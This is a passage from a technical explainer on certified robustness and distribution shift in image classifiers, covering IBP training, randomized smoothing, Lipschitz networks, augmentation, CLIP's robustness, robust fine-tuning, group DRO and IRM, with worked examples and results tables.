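With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$. In the example, it is 0.554 for the original image, 0.644 for the worst allowed image, and 0.744 for the IBP bound. Adversarial training minimises a loss that may be lower than the true worst-case loss, while the IBP loss is never lower.

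Training can reduce the IBP loss by making the network more robust or by making it easier to bound. Suppose training changes the first neuron to $\text{ReLU}(2x_2)$ and removes the second. The margin stays the same wherever $x_1 \ge x_2$, but the IBP interval is now 0.1 to 0.5, so the proof succeeds.

Real networks adapt in the same way. Gowal and colleagues started with no perturbation and slowly raised the limit, while lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.5. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP alone then certified 31.6% of test images, and a far slower exact solver certified 32.0%. Training was also fast, at 3.5 seconds per epoch on a small digit classifier, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for seven-step adversarial training.

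### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Other verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input, which gives tighter bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) nevertheless found that none consistently beat IBP when used for training. It attributes this to sudden jumps in the loss that some of the tighter bounds produce, which make the loss hard to minimize with gradient steps. For example, some methods bound a ReLU from below with whichever of two straight lines fits better, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the line and make the loss jump. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss so that training can benefit from tight bounds.

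IBP has a drawback of its own. The boxes stay small only if the weights do, which limits what the network can learn and lowers clean accuracy. Later methods therefore mix IBP with attacks. MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an attack that finds the worst case, the loss in the example is 0.654. SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), instead attacks the image and then propagates a smaller box around the result. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, so the guarantee comes only from running a verifier on the trained network.

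Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack loss with a comparison to an adversarially trained teacher. The new network learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. On TinyImageNet, a small 200-class version of ImageNet, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.05 raised clean accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but certified accuracy collapsed once $\alpha$ fell below a certain point.

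This table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Melis and colleagues compiled for networks with ReLU:

| Method | Clean, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

Mixing helps a great deal at the smaller limit but hardly changes certified accuracy at the larger one, where SortNet, an older network with a special architecture, reaches 40.4%.

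Even these differences partly reflect tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) found that the advantage of newer methods shrank once the older ones had equally good settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched hundreds of combinations of settings and found that plain IBP was still competitive at 8/255. They also point out that researchers in this field commonly tune on the test set. Every method did worse when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead.

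### Randomised smoothing

Bounding a large network layer by layer is hard, but randomized smoothing can give a guarantee without analyzing the network's layers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer. A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority.

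If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$, then no change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the majority. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the shares refer to all possible noise, not just the sampled copies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and at least 90% of noisy copies come out as "frog", which leaves at most 10% for any other class. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. With 98% of the votes, it would be 0.51.

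The formula holds for any network, but one trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy ones, which splits its votes among classes. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the network on images with the same level of noise. The guarantee still applies only to the majority vote, and this training doesn't make the network itself robust. The noise-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench classified no images correctly under AutoAttack.

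Estimating the vote shares reliably takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about two months, so they certified 500. A prediction without a radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the program then returned no answer for 12% of images. Because the shares are estimated from a sample, each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

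Later work puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise before each vote. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, which changes the images that reach the classifier. Training the classifier to withstand these errors raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Lipschitz-constrained training

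A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function can magnify a change in its input. If a network's scores have Lipschitz constant $K$ and the top class leads by $M$, no change with an L2 size below $M/(\sqrt{2}K)$ can alter the answer. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $K$, but it is usually far too large to be useful. For example, ten layers with a constant of 3 each give 59,049. Lipschitz-constrained training keeps every layer's constant at 1 or below, typically with weight matrices that rotate their input without stretching it, and uses a loss that rewards a large lead. A large lead isn't enough without the constraint. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that near one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24. Computing the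 certificate takes only one pass through the network. However, standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method doesn't work for ordinary transformers.

### What a guarantee costs in accuracy

Melis and colleagues measured clean, attacked and certified accuracy on the same small architecture, which makes theirs the clearest comparison at equal limits.

| Dataset and pixel limit | Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
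|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Each of the zeros is based on only ten images. For the certified CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the accuracy measured under attack is within a point of the proven accuracy, so its true robustness is known almost exactly. Training for this guarantee lowers clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under attack by 5. The gap to the best adversarially trained models is much wider. The RobustBench leader has 93.6% clean accuracy and about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit.

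Full ImageNet is even harder for IBP. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and allowed changes of 1/255. Their IBP network had 16.0% clean accuracy and 6.1% certified accuracy, while adversarial training gave 48.5% clean accuracy and 30.0% accuracy under PGD attack.

Lipschitz-constrained networks have scaled better, though their certificates cover L2 changes. The strongest recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), whose optimizer keeps the weight matrices orthogonal as it updates them. The table compares these results with those of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks.

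| Network | Dataset | L2 distance | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
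| Smoothed ResNet-50 (2019) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

At a distance of 1, smoothing from 2019 still outperforms the 2026 network by a wide margin, for users who can accept its extra computation and small chance of error. Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack at these distances, so their results don't show how much the constraint reduces robustness.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the training data. Adding generated images to the training set of one CIFAR-10 network with 256 million weights raised its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%, and its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%.

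### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes up to its stated size. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because for any larger change, some network with the same shares would give a different answer.

A certificate also covers only one way of measuring the size of a change. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally reaches an L2 distance of 1 after less than one brightness step (1/255) per value. A certificate at that distance therefore doesn't cover the usual ImageNet attack, which changes each value by up to four steps. Conversely, a certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per value doesn't cover an attacker who repaints a single pixel.

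The proof also applies to an idealised network, and the software that implements it can invalidate the guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.4% of test digits at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. Some programs also estimate Lipschitz constants with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large.

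Finally, a certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the model's answer, but that answer may be wrong. If a model mistakes a cow in a foggy photograph for a horse, a certificate for that photograph only guarantees that the model will still answer "horse" after small changes. Certified accuracy on clear photographs doesn't limit how often such mistakes happen in fog, which changes most pixels by far more than 8/255. According to *CTBENCH*, certified training could improve accuracy under distribution shift, but only tests on shifted data can show whether it does.

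## Do augmentation and broader training data protect against distribution shift?

The main approach to handling fog or an unfamiliar image style is to train on more varied images, since neither adversarial training nor a certificate guarantees any protection against these changes. Developers can alter the images they already have, which is called augmentation, or collect images from more sources.

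### Noise in training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others

The simplest augmentation is random noise. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table shows their accuracy in percent. Shot noise is the grain in photographs taken in low light.

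| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Pixelation | Fog | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3 | 67.7 | 73.2 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 89.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| With AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 70.7 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by almost 6 points but made the network much worse on foggy and low-contrast images. The gain nearly disappears if the error on each corruption is divided by the ordinary network's error before averaging. The noise-trained network then scores 98, compared with 100 for the ordinary network (lower is better), because its error on low-contrast images more than doubled.

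Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which breaks an image into waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad shapes, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Noise has far more high-frequency content than a natural image. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

To see which frequencies a network depends on, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the error rate. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks made much fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. Yin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training make a network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies, which is a disadvantage in fog.

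Frequency content alone doesn't predict which augmentation will help. When Yin and colleagues trained a network with low-frequency noise that had the same average frequency content as fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of rising. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies.

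Training on varied image transformations improved robustness more than training on noise. AutoAugment uses a mixture of transformations that a search procedure tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because those changes would have given it an unfair advantage on the benchmark. The reduced version still improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation. In another test, a network trained on all the benchmark's corruptions except contrast reached 90% accuracy on contrast.

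### AugMix and DeepAugment

AugMix gets its variety from chance instead of a search. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it, or reducing its number of colour levels. They left out any operation that overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It makes three altered copies, applying one to three randomly chosen operations to each.
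2. It blends the three copies with random weights.
3. It blends the result with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. It repeats the first three steps to get a second mixed image.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in the original image and 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies blend to 0.58. A final mix of 60% original and 40% blend gives 0.53. A long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, and blending prevents this.

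The loss then rewards the network for treating all three versions alike:

$$L = \text{CE}(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\left[\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, M) + \text{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, M) + \text{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, M)\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the list of probabilities for the original image, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the lists for the mixed images, $M$ is the average of the three lists, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes, if the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to the correct class on the three images, the average is 0.7 and the penalty is $0.068\lambda$. If all three probabilities are the same, the penalty is zero.

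On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (its error relative to AlexNet's) from 80.6% to 68.4%. Its error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Tests on CIFAR-10-C show how much each part contributes:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9% |
| Random operations | 17.0% |
| Random operations and the consistency penalty | 14.7% |
| Random operations and blending | 13.1% |
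| All three (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Random operations account for most of the gain. They also did better than Hendrycks and colleagues' restricted version of AutoAugment, which had an error of 23.9% with the same network. On ImageNet-C, however, AutoAugment had a lower mean corruption error than random operations (72.7% compared with 76.1%), so searching for augmentations may still be worthwhile on some datasets.

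DeepAugment, described in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), makes stranger images. It passes each training image through a network built to compress or sharpen pictures, but deliberately disrupts the network's processing, for example by zeroing or negating some of its weights. The output still shows the same object, with unusual distortions. In the paper's tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%. AugMix lowered it to 65.3%, DeepAugment to 60.4%, and the two together to 53.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the AugMix paper, which has a different baseline.

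### Do the gains carry over to natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes carried over to natural shifts little or not at all. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed this using new test sets. One, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroideries. Another contains 1,000 photographs with real rather than simulated blur. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50.

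| Training | Ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes | ImageNet-R | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| Both | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

With both augmentations, the error on renditions fell by almost 11 points while the error on ordinary photographs stayed about the same, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the improvement. But the gain on real blur was only about a third of the gain on simulated blur, so an augmentation that helps on a synthetic benchmark can also help on real images, but by less.

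Augmentation hardly helped with other shifts. A network trained to recognise types of shops from North American street photographs had an error rate of 27.2% on similar photographs and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error rate to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On photographs of clothing that differed from the training images in zoom, viewpoint or degree of obstruction, the methods improved results roughly as much as expected from their scores on ordinary test images.

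These results conflict less with those of Taori and colleagues than they seem to. Augmentation mostly changes texture and fine detail, and it helps when the natural shift does the same. It doesn't teach a network how the appearance of a category varies between countries, such as what bakeries look like in France.

Broader training data can protect against a distribution shift if they include examples like those the model will encounter after the shift. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a large network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Its error on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same architecture without that pretraining. However, Instagram has many such renditions, which the people who built ImageNet had tried to exclude, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift at all for the Instagram network.

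### What makes CLIP robust?

The same doubt applies to CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, but CLIP models lose only about 6. They also have high effective robustness on several other natural shifts, meaning they do better than their ImageNet accuracy predicts.

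CLIP differs from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

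To test whether training on captions explained CLIP's robustness, they traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags. This gave them images with both captions and class labels. They then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's training method, and another on the class labels. On most of the shifts, the two networks showed roughly the same relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift, and neither came close to CLIP's effective robustness. Starting the caption training with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

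The best network trained on the original captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so this experiment is weak evidence about accurate models. A second experiment avoids part of the problem by using a dataset that does make models robust. YFCC-15M has about 15 million captioned Flickr images. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Both had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet.

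There was also little evidence for the other possible causes. In over a hundred trials, changing the prompts increased effective robustness only by making the model less accurate. Contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images because, in earlier studies, training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

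The remaining explanation is the source of the images. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the images' diversity, but their experiments show only that changing the dataset changes robustness, not which property of the dataset is responsible.

### Had CLIP already seen the test?

One property of the training data that may matter is its similarity to the test images. OpenAI's training data are private, so researchers instead use LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. It contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches.

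Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP after removing training images that closely resembled the test sketches. They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added the ImageNet training set. For each sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is.

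Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy would be expected to reach about 14%. The most similar images therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

But deleting the closest matches to a sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training data. In the follow-up *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly pruned training set were renditions, such as drawings and paintings. So they tried to remove all renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and kept only the images it classified with high confidence. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test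 sets.

The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Test sets of photographs | Test sets of renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Filtering renditions out of CLIP's training data cut its accuracy on them by more than half. The proportional drop was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more data alone would close the gap. The 17.8% accuracy after filtering may be slightly too high, because the classifier used for filtering is wrong about 2% of the images it accepts as photographs, which would be over a million images in the largest training set.

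The two studies are consistent because they concern different kinds of similarity. CLIP can do well on a test sketch without training on a near-copy of it, as long as its training data includes many sketches. Large numbers of photographs also help a little, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

The result doesn't explain all of CLIP's robustness, though. On shifted test sets of photographs, including ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Web photographs may include odd angles and backgrounds more often than ImageNet does, but this experiment didn't isolate their effect.

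*CLIMP* (2026) replaced CLIP's vision transformer with Mamba, a different kind of network, and argues that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. Its best version averaged 35.2% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, 2 points more than the best transformer in the comparison. The claim about data rests on only one of the five, where CLIMP beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many images, and one test set is too little to set aside the evidence on training data.

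*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's vision transformers handle Gaussian noise worse than transformers with supervised pretraining. It traced the weakness mainly to the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Replacing these constants with another standard set made CLIP more robust. Broad training data evidently don't protect against every shift, and a difference in robustness that seems to come from the data can come from a minor preprocessing setting.

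### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Fine-tuning can undo some of the robustness a model gained in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Across ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on ordinary test data and 59% on shifted data, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%.

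A small example shows why. Suppose the right answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the pretrained part of the model computes the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. The last layer multiplies this feature by a number $v$ that starts at zero. $x_2$ is zero in all the fine-tuning data.

Linear probing changes only $v$, which ends at 2, so the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and the feature's $x_1$ coefficient together, but the $x_2$ coefficient stays fixed because its gradient is always zero. With very small steps, fine-tuning ends with $v = 1.25$ and the feature $1.6x_1 + x_2$, so the model computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. This fits the training data perfectly, but at $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ the model returns 1.25 instead of 2.

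The damage happens because the last layer starts out wrong and the features change to compensate. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first and full fine-tuning afterwards. In the example, the second stage would start with zero loss and change nothing. In their experiments, where pretrained features were good but not perfect, this order beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on ordinary test data and 10 points under shift. Linear probing adds little computation. When the features were good and the shift was large, ordinary fine-tuning did not match linear probing under shift at any point in training, so stopping it early was no substitute.

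Fine-tuning did better than linear probing under shift when the pretrained features were poorer or the shift was small, as with CIFAR-10.1. Kumar and colleagues found that linear probing followed by fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 than fine-tuning alone.

### Averaging the weights

Another remedy works after fine-tuning is over. WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning:

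$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned model's, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is right when the score is positive. An image from the new task has features (2, −1), and a shifted image has features (−1, 2).

| Model | Weights | Score, new task | Score, shifted image |
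|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | −1 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned | (3, 1) | 5 | −1 |
| Average, α = 0.5 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Each model gets one image wrong, but the average gets both right. The average scores lower than the better model on each image, but any positive score is correct. Any α between 1/6 and 5/6 gets both right. But a developer who tests only on the new task couldn't tell α = 0.5 from α = 1, because both get the first image right.

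Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning starts from the original model. Deep networks aren't linear, so averaging the weights of two of them could otherwise easily produce a useless model. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* reports that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes the benefit as higher accuracy under shift with no loss on the fine-tuning task. The averaged model is a single network, so it is no slower than the original.

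Averaging can be combined with changes to fine-tuning. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) trained a new model to imitate the WiSE-FT average, and this model did significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's proposed method, fine-tuning on masked images, did even better, especially under shift.

*Model soups* (2022) applies the idea to several fine-tuned models. Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the version with the best validation score. Averaging the weights of several versions often gives a better model than the best single version, again with no extra computation at inference.

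## Do losses designed for distribution shift beat ordinary training?

A developer who can't collect more varied data can change the loss instead. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. Several alternatives are designed to stop a network from relying on spurious features. They can help a great deal when the developer knows the spurious feature in advance, but on broader benchmarks none has clearly beaten ERM.

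### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background:

| | Land background | Water background |
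|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but none of the 240 in the two small groups. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average (weighted by the group sizes in training) but only 60.0% on the worst group.

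### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The reasoning is that the test data may contain the same groups in any proportions, and a model with a low loss on its worst group has a low loss on every such mixture.

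The table shows how the ranking of three models depends on the objective. The losses are made up, but the group sizes come from Waterbirds. Model A relies mostly on the background, model C mostly on the bird, and model B on both.

| Group | Share of training images | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
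| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| **Average over images** | | **0.10** | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| **Average over groups** | | 0.64 | **0.22** | 0.24 |
| **Worst group** | | 1.80 | 0.50 | **0.35** |

Model A is best under ERM, and model C is best under group DRO. Model B is best if every group counts equally, which a developer can arrange by sampling each group equally often.

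Counting every group equally can still leave the worst one with a high error. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of one model with an error of 0.3 in every domain and another with no errors in half the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. The second has the lower average error, 0.25.

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group during training. At each step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

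### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training image, which brings both the average loss and the highest group loss close to zero. Group DRO then has little left to improve, even if the network has only memorised the 56 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly by adding strong regularisation, either a much larger penalty on the weights or very early stopping.

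The table shows worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, because few of the blond people in the training set are men.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, many epochs | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
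| Much larger penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation makes ERM worse on the rare groups, because a network that can't fit every example gets the lowest average loss by fitting the larger groups at the expense of the smallest. With the larger penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly, even on the Waterbirds training set.

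Much of the gain on Waterbirds comes from giving rare groups more weight. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with equal sampling of the groups, and 91.4% with group DRO. But equal sampling isn't a reliable substitute for group DRO. On MultiNLI, it scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are the spurious feature.

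Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, though the labels needn't be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, and group DRO still reached 78.9%. A harder problem is that the makeup of a group may change between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a small Waterbirds group in this way, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

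### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to find spurious features without anyone having to specify them in advance. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and green differs between the countries, so it is probably spurious. The shape of a cow is the same in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training environment, which here means each country's photographs.

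Checking this exactly is too hard, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\sum_{e} \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \left. \frac{\partial R_e(w f)}{\partial w} \right|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of the model $f$ in environment $e$. The penalty is zero if scaling the model's output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

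Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

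The penalty can make a model that uses the digit score better than one that uses the colour. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. One model outputs 0.7 or −0.7 depending on the colour, and another outputs 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the digit. Over the two training environments, the colour model has a total loss of 0.51 and the digit model 0.75, so ERM selects the colour model. But the ideal output for the colour model is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, which gives it a penalty of 0.0098. For the digit model, 0.5 is ideal in both, so its penalty is zero. When $\lambda$ times the penalty is added to the loss, the digit model has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 24.5.

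In the experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

### Theoretical objections to IRM

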